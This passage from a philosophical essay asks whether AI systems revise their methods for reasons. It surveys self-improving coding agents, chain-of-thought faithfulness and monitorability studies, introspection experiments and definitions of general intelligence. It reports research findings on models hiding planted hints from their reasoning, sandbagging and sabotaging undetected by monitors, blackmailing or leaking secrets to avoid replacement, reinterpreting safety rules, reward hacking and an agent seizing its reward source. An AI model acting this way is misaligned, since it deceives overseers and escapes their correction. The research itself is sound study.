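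SEAL's revisions last longer than a conversation but not indefinitely, since the model gradually did worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones. SEAL also shows less sign of revising for a reason than the coding agents do. The model came to write more detailed lists because the outer loop reinforced the lists that worked, and this would happen even if nothing in the model represented why detail helps. This is closer to what Sellars called pattern-governed behaviour.

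### Algorithms for other people's problems

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind system of that name as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. The system mostly revises programs other than its own. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains its two main components. A language model varies some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. The best programs become the starting point for more variations.

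AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 grids in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 grids that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 grid as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 grids and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found the first method that takes 48 for grids of complex numbers. When this method is applied level by level to very large grids, the work grows roughly as N^2.792, where N is the length of a side, instead of N^2.807 with Strassen's method.

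In Lovelace's terms, nobody knew how to order a computer to multiply these grids in 48 steps, but people knew how to order it to search for a way. Google DeepMind hadn't made AlphaEvolve available to outside researchers when it announced the system, but Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* quotes Mario Krenn, who leads an AI research group, calling the paper "quite spectacular". *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that has since matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

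People still have to say what counts as a better program. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer starts by providing instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator. Preparing these can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. The users, not AlphaEvolve, realized this, much as the clerk discovered that arrival dates no longer measured what she wanted.

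Google DeepMind also announced that AlphaEvolve had made training more efficient for the language models it is built on. The company's engineers still decided what to optimise and when to train.

### AI systems as researchers

People revise the basic algorithms of AI systems by doing AI research. If AI systems could take over that research, it would be harder to say that a machine always needs an engineer to rework it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude writes 80% of its own code. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only one part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, also reports that human review became the bottleneck at the company as Claude produced more code.

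In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave this kind of work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to develop training methods to reduce a particular fault in another model, such as deceiving users, flattering them or giving in to attempts to get around its safety rules. Their methods significantly reduced the targeted faults across the ten tested. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents hadn't worked with, in longer test conversations and in models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The researchers chose these faults partly because many of them already have public benchmarks, which let an agent test a method, check the score and try again.

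Kirgis and colleagues tested research without such a guide in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released newer models since. Still, the two studies together suggest that agents do much better when somebody has already decided how to measure success.

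### Which kinds of revision the systems show

| System | What changed | What proposed the change | What decided whether it was better | What the system couldn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (design only) | Any of its software | A search for proofs | A proof of higher expected utility | Some reserved storage; its utility function, unless the old one favours the new one |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | The agent, after reading its own logs | Coding benchmarks | Weights, benchmarks, archive, choice of parents |
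| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including the part that makes changes | That same part | Scores on set tasks | Weights, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| SEAL | Its weights | The model, by writing data and choosing settings | Questions and puzzles from outside | The update procedure and the questions |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a user's problem | Language models | The user's evaluator | The evaluator |
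| Automated researchers | Another model's training | Claude Opus 4.8 agents | Mainly safety benchmarks | The faults they had to reduce |

The evidence is strongest for lasting revision. Coding agents changed their own methods and kept the changes, which also helped on other tasks and with other models. Hyperagents also changed their method for finding improvements. So (2) is false if it means that no current system can make lasting changes to its own methods in response to evidence that they work badly. These systems are experimental, though, and an ordinary chatbot has no comparable way to edit its scaffold.

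Live-SWE-Agent comes closest to local revision, since it changes its tools in the middle of a task. The researchers told the agents to improve their own code, but didn't tell them to add a memory or replace the editing tool. Unlike the clerk, the agents didn't have to notice for themselves that a revision was needed.

None of the working systems revised the standard used to evaluate it, but they did revise lower-level standards. A hyperagent that writes a reward function, for example, chooses the standard by which a robot learns. On the torso task, where the researchers had chosen height as the measure of success, the hyperagent's reward functions scored 0.372, slightly better than the 0.348 scored by a function that rewarded height directly.

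### Whether selection by a score is revision for reasons

A critic can object that these systems don't revise anything for reasons of their own. They produce variations, and a score that someone else supplies determines which ones survive. Natural selection works like this too, and the reasons it produces are what Dennett calls free-floating. By the same argument, the good reason for giving the coding agent a better editing tool was not the agent's own.

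This would be right if the variations were blind, but random edits to a program usually break it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine found its improvements in only 80 tries. The mathematics grading experiment gives better evidence. The original and transferred hyperagents had the same scoring and number of rounds, but the original ones typically made no progress, while the transferred ones did very well. Since selection by score worked identically in both groups, the difference must come from how they produced their changes.

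The transferred agents may have made better proposals by drawing on a stock of improvements that usually help, rather than by responding to reasons. Researchers could test this by altering the logs. Suppose an agent's log shows that it keeps failing because it replaces whole files when it means to change one line. If researchers rewrite the log so that the failures come from running out of time, an agent that responds to reasons should propose something else. The main experiments don't settle this question, because they varied which agent made the changes and whether there was an archive.

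A defender of the machines can also reply that people choose their methods by results. Cooks, doctors and engineers keep what works, often long before anyone can explain why, and someone else often sets the measure of success, as someone did for the clerk. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an outside score is enough to disqualify a revision. A better test result is itself a reason to prefer a method, and a person who switches because of it acts for that reason.

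The reply doesn't remove every difference, because people can also notice when a measure no longer serves its purpose, as the clerk did with arrival dates. A benchmark is likewise only a convenient measure of how well an agent writes code. An agent might raise its score in ways that make its code less safe or harder to understand, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could worsen this problem. The agents in *Hyperagents* never saw the final test tasks, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still game the scores it trains on.

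An agent that cared what the benchmark was for would have reason to reject a change that raised its score in this way. The agents in these experiments could not change how they were scored, because the researchers had deliberately prevented this. They could therefore make the clerk's kind of revision at every level except the top one, and we can't tell from the experiments whether they would have made it there.

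## Whether the reasons models give govern what they do

A coding agent that edits its own scaffold usually writes down a reason first, such as a fault it has found in its logs. A chatbot working on the housing list might write "the northern post sat in a depot for a week, so arrival dates would be unfair" and then rank that district by postmark. If the thought about fairness led the model to use postmarks, it revised its method for a reason. But it may have chosen postmarks by association and written the sentence about fairness only because people tend to write such things at that point. The text would look the same in both cases, so researchers change the question, the reasoning text or the activity inside the network and see what happens to the answer.

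### Planting a hint

Many current models are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it states what actually produced the answer. In the usual test, a researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches from B to D, the remark probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. Several paragraphs of chemistry in favour of D that never mention the professor count as unfaithful.

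Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave this test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included a claim that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, a tag that looked like an answer key, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and a claim that somebody had got into the answer key without permission. For any one question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. These hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that it did in 7,161 cases:

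7,161 / 10,276 ≈ 69.7%

Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended little on model size and more on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's hint 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

Young took the categories of hint from Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 results looked much worse. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were also longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints, which may have been harder to leave unmentioned. The scoring method matters too. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when Young first searched for telltale phrases and sent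 only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. So no single percentage measures how faithful a model is.

Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, though an answer is also shorter than the reasoning behind it and must omit most of it.

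These results are evidence against taking a model's explanation at face value, but they do less to show that models don't respond to reasons. An expert's opinion is often a good reason to change one's answer, and a model that changes its answer because of the professor has responded to a consideration and then failed to report it. The shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them made a similar mistake.

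In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple programs that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. The model may have decided first and made up its reasoning afterwards, but the reasoning could also have led to the decision. Similarly, a colleague who knows the clerk well could predict, before she starts thinking, that news of the depot will make her switch to postmarks, even if her thinking is what leads her to switch. To find out whether the reasoning makes a difference, researchers have to interfere with it.

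### Reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Developers read chains of thought to catch a model that is about to do something harmful. The text only has to contain enough clues for them to do this, a property researchers call monitorability. It does not have to be fully faithful.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation, which calls the drop a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol could and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes carry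 out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of a secret code hidden in innocent-looking text. It also stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

A model that can decide what to write in its reasoning has more control over its own working than one that can't, but this ability also makes its written reasoning weaker evidence of why it acts as it does. If a model like Astra wrote that it had switched to postmarks for fairness, we would have less reason to believe it than if an older model had written the same thing.

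The network's design could eventually make such text rarer. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass their intermediate results through the same blocks several times, so the model can do more of the work between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. That would seriously hinder anyone trying to supervise these systems, but it would not make the systems less responsive to reasons, just as the clerk still has her reasons when she stops thinking aloud.

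### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments show that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. A 2025 Anthropic study of addition went further by comparing a model's account of its method with the method itself. The researchers used a tool they had developed, which Anthropic describes as a kind of microscope for AI. It identifies features, which are patterns of activity in the network that represent something recognisable, and traces how some features activate others.

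They asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for 36 + 59. It worked along two routes at once:

1. One route dealt in rough sizes. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other dealt only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced the answer in that same conversation, they found the same two routes as before and no carrying.

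The last-digit feature turned up in unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature helps to produce the answer.

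The explanation was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the weights until the sums were correct, whatever method produced them. The model learned to explain addition by imitating text in which people describe carrying, and nothing in training required that explanation to match the method it used.

A critic can fairly say that a system can't revise a procedure it doesn't know it has. If estimating rough sizes had begun to produce wrong sums, Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have found that process in itself and replaced it. But it could have written out the sum digit by digit and carried the 1 on the page, a new method that it could both follow and describe. People are in much the same position. The clerk doesn't know how her brain gets 15 from 6 and 9, but she could revise her rule without knowing this because she could read the rule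 off a card. Revising a method requires access to it at the level of description where the change happens. The model's false confidence about how it adds is a separate fault, since a person asked how she added 6 and 9 can say that she just knows the answer.

The researchers also found that the same model could be faithful on one problem and unfaithful on another. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it really did work out the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have and apparently guessed. When a user said he had worked a problem out by hand and got 4, the model worked backwards from that answer. Its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. Whenever the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's reasoning ended at the new one. In the square-root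 problem, it kept getting 8 whatever the user suggested. All these examples come from one model, and the researchers chose cases their tools could explain, so we can't infer from them how often models behave in these ways.

### When reasoning changes the answer

Everything a model writes becomes part of its context, so a chain of thought could affect the answer even when it poorly describes what goes on inside the network. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Claude models, as Young recounts. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, and then let the model answer. The model was relying on a step if a mistake inserted there changed the answer; otherwise the step was idle. Rewording a step changes its phrasing but keeps its content, which helps to separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of particular words. The answers depended on the reasoning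 much more in some tasks than in others.

Reasoning models also stop partway through a method and try another. When DeepSeek introduced R1 in January 2025, it published a passage in which a forerunner of the model stopped partway through solving an equation and started over. DeepSeek had rewarded the forerunner mainly for right answers and had not taught it to reconsider. Such passages are now common. They resemble what Luchins wanted from the participants in his water-jar experiments, but a model may write "wait" out of habit. It would help to know whether a model breaks off more often when its method is failing than when it is working.

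The Anthropic researchers who studied addition traced what happened inside a model when it began to answer a request and then refused. The request, hidden in a word puzzle, was for dangerous instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the puzzle, began to give the instructions, then started its second sentence with "However" and refused. The model had not identified what the user was asking for while it was assembling the hidden word letter by letter. Its features for a dangerous request became active only after it had begun to state the request in its own words. By then it was in the middle of a sentence, which it tended to finish. When the researchers strengthened one of these features earlier, the model could refuse immediately.

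In this case, the network represented a consideration against what the model was doing, and this changed what the model did next, though nobody had asked it to reconsider. A critic can reply that developers train models heavily to refuse dangerous requests, so this is Lovelace's "specified contingency" again. That is partly right, but the developers specified only the kind of request, and the model had to recognise that its own half-finished answer was an instance of it. The delay until the end of the sentence is harder to defend, because grammar has nothing to do with whether the instructions are dangerous.

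Developers can also train revision directly. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of principles in its prompt, and revises it. During training, each question comes with a different list, drawn at random from a large pool, so the model can't simply memorise one set of principles. It gets a reward when a judge prefers the revision to the draft. The method teaches a model to adapt its answers to whatever standards a user supplies, and it produces a written explanation of each revision. But the judge compares answers, so a model could earn the reward with revisions that are better for reasons other than the ones it wrote down.

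### Whether a model can observe its own states

Models might give some false explanations because they cannot detect anything about their own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for cases where they can by putting known contents into a network and asking the model about them. The experiments, which Anthropic first made public in 2025, used Claude models up to Opus 4.1.

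Lindsey found the pattern for "bread" by recording the network's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the network's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before the word appeared in its answer, and then named the concept correctly. If the word had appeared first, the model could have detected the injection by reading its own text.

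At the best setting, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more inclined to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its successes. Failures were often odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful answers described how the thought felt in ways that Lindsey couldn't verify and suspected the model of making up. Lindsey told VentureBeat that "believing everything the model tells you about itself" would be the wrong lesson, but also that the task was unusually hard because training hadn't prepared the model for it.

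In another experiment, which bears more directly on reasons, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the network's activity before that word, the model tended to accept the word as its own and explain it. So the model used its earlier internal state, and not only the text, to judge whether it had meant the word. Most participants in the choice-blindness experiments failed at something similar, though their task was different. But the model was also easily fooled into taking responsibility for an intention that Lindsey had planted.

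Later work suggests that training hides some of this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B used largely different parts of its network to detect an injection and to name the injected concept. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect injections in 42.3% of trials without one, so its claims were worthless. Another model could tell trials with an injection from trials without one after training that compared better answers with worse ones, but not after training that only imitated good answers. Removing the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar gap in an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose internal activity registered an injection while it answered that there was none.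 A model's denial that it has insight into itself is therefore about as unreliable as its claim to have it.

But noticing "bread" is far simpler than knowing why one switched to postmarks. To know why, a model would have to register that the delay and the rule's purpose together led to the change. Injecting a single concept can't test for this.

### Teaching rules together with their reasons

Developers face a practical version of the question about the clerk when they decide whether to train a model on rules alone or also explain the rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude mostly favours explanation and judgement. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes it, clear rules make behaviour predictable but "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", while judgement can adapt to new situations. OpenAI describes its Model Spec, a comparable document,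 as covering both background values and explicit rules.

Including reasons in a model's training can affect more than the surface behaviour it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents appealed to affordability and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

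Copies that read the documents but never trained on the cheese conversations showed the wider preferences less strongly, so the documents' talk about affordability does not fully explain the effect. The reasons and the examples worked together, as if the model had learned what the cheese preferences were for. This resembles the check of varying the point of the clerk's rule, except that here the point changed during training and not in the middle of a task.

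Li and colleagues then tried a more serious case. They put a model in charge of a fictional company's email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets. They compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for each, and one added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions made the models behave better than the bare rules did.

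Reasons had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. The rates were:

| Model | Rules only | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic. The researchers wanted Claude Sonnet 4 to stop misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in those conversations also explained its behaviour by its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The explanations were in the visible answer, not in a private chain of thought.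 The researchers used a different prompt to produce them, so other improvements in the answers may have contributed to the drop.

They did as well with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user had the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The most important step in preparing these conversations was having Claude reread its draft next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% for one trained on the drafts. Claude's revisions therefore changed more than the wording. But the researchers had told Claude to revise and had given it the standard.

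Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. It was as if the training had taught it how to behave in the test but not the reason for behaving that way.

Explanations may not always matter most. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method of Li and colleagues to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that example conversations effectively gave the model traits that carried over to new situations.

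### When following an instruction defeats its purpose

The clerk departed from the wording of her rule to serve its purpose. A model guilty of policy misuse also departs from a rule's wording and offers an argument about what the rule really means, but its reading defeats the rule's purpose. Any system that can revise rules for reasons can also rationalize breaking them, so it matters that models trained on the reasons did this less. But policy misuse covers only cases where the model should have followed the rule, so this finding doesn't show what a model does when it should depart from one.

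Training on a score provides evidence of the opposite failure, in which a system meets the literal criterion it was given but ignores the purpose. Young reports that Chen and colleagues studied training that rewarded models for exploiting planted hints. Such a score is supposed to measure whether a model can solve problems, but nobody had told the models this. They learned to use the hints, which defeated the score's purpose, and mentioned doing so in their reasoning text in fewer than 2% of cases.

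The housing list could be used for a direct test. The instructions would ask the model to rank applications by arrival date, giving fairness to people who apply promptly as the reason in half the trials and the readability of date stamps in the other half. The model would also read many messages, which in half the trials of each kind would include news that the post was late. A model that responds to the reason should switch to postmarks only when the rule is for fairness and the post was late. A model that merely associates postal delays with postmarks would switch whenever the post was late, whichever reason was given, and one that follows instructions to the letter would never switch. Researchers could then delete or alter the sentence about fairness in the chain of thought to find out whether it had contributed to the decision.

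The existing experiments cover parts of this test. Li and colleagues varied the purpose, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning, and the model that refused mid-answer did so unprompted. Together these results are enough to reject (2) if it means that no current model ever changes course within a task because of a consideration against what it is doing. They don't show that models reliably notice, without help, that an ordinary instruction has stopped serving its purpose, which is the local revision the clerk's case requires.

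### Whose reason it is

Suppose a model passed all four versions of the housing test. If a reason belongs to a system when it controls the system's behaviour in the right way, then fairness would be the model's reason for using postmarks. Someone who agrees with Korsgaard would also require the model to endorse that reason, which is hard to test by experiment because training can produce endorsement too.

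*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its stated rules for itself agree with its behaviour. The training also improved agreement on 84 requests the model had not seen. Although we take such consistency as a sign of sincerity in people, training can produce it by changing either the behaviour to fit the stated rule or the stated rule to fit the behaviour. A clerk who favours her cousin could become consistent by stopping because she believes in fairness, or by continuing and saying that family comes first, but only in the first case does she let a principle govern what she does. A model can also become consistent easily by stating rules too vague to break, such as an aim to be good and respectful, so the researchers favoured rules precise enough for different judges to apply in the same way.

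In Lindsey's experiment with the planted word, the model treated an intention as its own because it found the intention in its earlier states, and it could not tell that someone else had put it there. But an outside origin can't be enough to stop the intention from being the model's own, since the clerk's concern for fairness has one too. An experiment can show that a concern controls what a model does, how widely it does so, and whether the model can report it. Whether that makes the concern the model's own depends on which account of owning a reason is right, and Korsgaard and her opponents could accept all the same results and still disagree.

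## Whether general intelligence requires this ability

Suppose a language model failed the housing test by sticking to arrival dates when it should have switched to postmarks. It would lack an ability the clerk has, but this would show that it lacks general intelligence only if general intelligence requires that ability, which is premise (3). A system can lack a useful ability and still be generally intelligent, just as a brilliant person can have no sense of direction. Researchers' definitions of general intelligence differ in how much revision they require.

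### Reward across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, and the formula depends only on the agent's actions, not on how it chooses them. An environment μ is any computable process that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and simpler environments count for more. A 10-bit program gives an environment a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

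Suppose a 10-bit program describes a housing office where the post is always on time, and a 12-bit program describes one where it is sometimes late. A clerk who always goes by arrival date earns the full reward of 1 in the first office but only 0.5 in the second, while a more flexible clerk earns 1 in both. Rewards are weighted by 1/1,024 in the first office and 1/4,096 in the second, so the rigid clerk's total is 1/1,024 + 0.5/4,096 = 4.5/4,096, and the flexible clerk's is 5/4,096. The full sum includes infinitely many environments where conditions change, so an agent that never changes its methods will do badly in many of them.

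This definition therefore requires something that looks like local revision, but it doesn't require the agent to change its method for a reason. It also doesn't require the agent to revise the standard, since the rewards come from the environment and the agent's score depends on collecting them.

### AIXI

Hutter had already described an agent, called AIXI, that gets the highest possible score on this measure. At every turn it follows the same steps:

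1. Find every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far, given AIXI's own actions.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), so that shorter programs count for more.
3. For each possible plan, average the future rewards that these programs predict, using the weights.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, then start again with the new observation and reward.

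Suppose only two programs fit what the housing office has done so far. One is 10 bits long and rewards lists in order of arrival. The other is 12 bits long and rewards lists in the order people applied. AIXI treats the first as four times as likely. Both programs give the same rewards as long as the post runs on time. If we ignore what AIXI could gain by experimenting, it orders the list by arrival date when the post is late, and gets no reward. This rules out the first program, so AIXI orders lists by postmark from then on. An explanation of the rule would also count as an observation, and could change the odds before AIXI lost any reward.

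AIXI always follows the same four steps and pursues reward, but it can replace every working method it has. If AIXI counts as generally intelligent, (3) is false when read as requiring a system to rework its lowest-level rules or its objective. AIXI is not a counterexample if (3) requires only that a system change its methods in response to evidence, because AIXI does this constantly.

Nobody can build AIXI because it is incomputable. Its first step requires knowing which programs will ever produce the right output, which would require solving the halting problem. Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only policies that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per turn. It searches in advance for proofs that a policy never overestimates its future reward. At each turn, it follows the proven policy with the highest reward estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl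 does at least as well as any policy within these limits that has such a proof. It needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps per turn, and if *l* is only 100 bits, 2^*l* is already about 10³⁰. But (3) is a claim about what general intelligence requires, so a possible system counts against it even if the system is too slow to use.

A better reply for the objector is that AIXI is optimal only by a measure that suits it. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that with a perverse choice of language, AIXI can start out nearly certain that any departure from some routine will lead to permanent disaster. As long as the routine brings in a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers its mistake. If we use the same language in Legg and Hutter's formula, this agent still gets the top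 score. So a top score doesn't guarantee that an agent will revise its methods in ways we would consider sensible, and AIXI is a convincing example of general intelligence only with a reasonable choice of language.

AIXI would also seize control of its source of rewards if it could, and reward itself instead of producing fair lists. The objector may see this as the failing of an agent that can't ask what its rewards are for. But in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, AIXI's behaviour would show that it had a bad goal, not that it lacked intelligence. We judge people in a similar way, since we don't think an embezzler is less intelligent because he disregards the purpose of the accounts.

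### Learning new skills and remembering them

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, its amount of experience, and how far the new tasks differ from its earlier ones. He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. By his definition, someone who can read a bus timetable after seeing one example shows more intelligence than someone who needs a thousand, even if they end up reading timetables equally well.

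In Chollet's formal model, an intelligent system produces a separate program for each task and improves that program after feedback. This is closer to (3) than Legg and Hutter's definition is, because it treats intelligence as making better procedures. But the part of the system that writes the programs can stay the same, and the task supplies the score, so a system could be highly intelligent in Chollet's sense without ever changing how it learns or what it counts as success.

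In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base this definition on human psychological testing and score AI systems on ten abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, working memory, and speed, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored less than 60%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what one learns.

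Their reasoning tests include a small version of the clerk's problem, modelled on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a system has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. In the Wisconsin test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only whether each card is in the right place. After a run of successes, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain keep using the old rule, however often they hear that it is wrong. Psychologists use this as a sign of a specific impairment, and such patients may do well on other tests of intelligence. This makes it harder to argue that having any general intelligence requires the ability to drop a failing rule.

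The memory test is relevant to whether a system's revisions last. A model that worked out that postal delays matter but had forgotten it by the next day would do badly on this test. Hendrycks and colleagues think a very long context covers up this gap in memory rather than closing it. But their test measures whether a system retains information, and a system could remember every message it read without changing any of its methods.

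### Whether an oracle would be intelligent

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, and deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. This takes both breadth, meaning ability in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two.

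In passages that Daily Nous quotes, they admit that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as people do, and that even coding agents typically wait for a task from a user. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They think such a system would count as intelligent even if it never set itself a goal.

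This is a good argument against requiring a system to choose its own tasks, but it is much less effective against requiring the clerk's ability. Suppose an official shows the oracle the week's applications and messages and asks it to rank the applications. If the oracle ranks them by arrival date and mentions the late post only when he asks about it, its answer is poor. Noticing that a rule no longer serves its purpose is part of doing the task well, whoever started the conversation. A system without any autonomy in Chen and colleagues' sense may therefore still need to revise methods without a hint.

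The commentary's own definition also suggests that general intelligence requires this ability, because people judge every day whether a method still serves its purpose. The word "almost" in the definition allows Chen and colleagues to leave out some abilities, but it would be odd to leave out this one when their list includes practical reasoning. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed a similar tension over bodies. The commentary defines general intelligence by what people can do, but it treats the demand for a body as biased towards humans, although controlling a body is one of the things people can do. Will Conner, who also commented there, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. He complained that the commentary offered little argument against this beyond saying that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but autonomy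 could matter for responsibility and also be necessary for intelligence.

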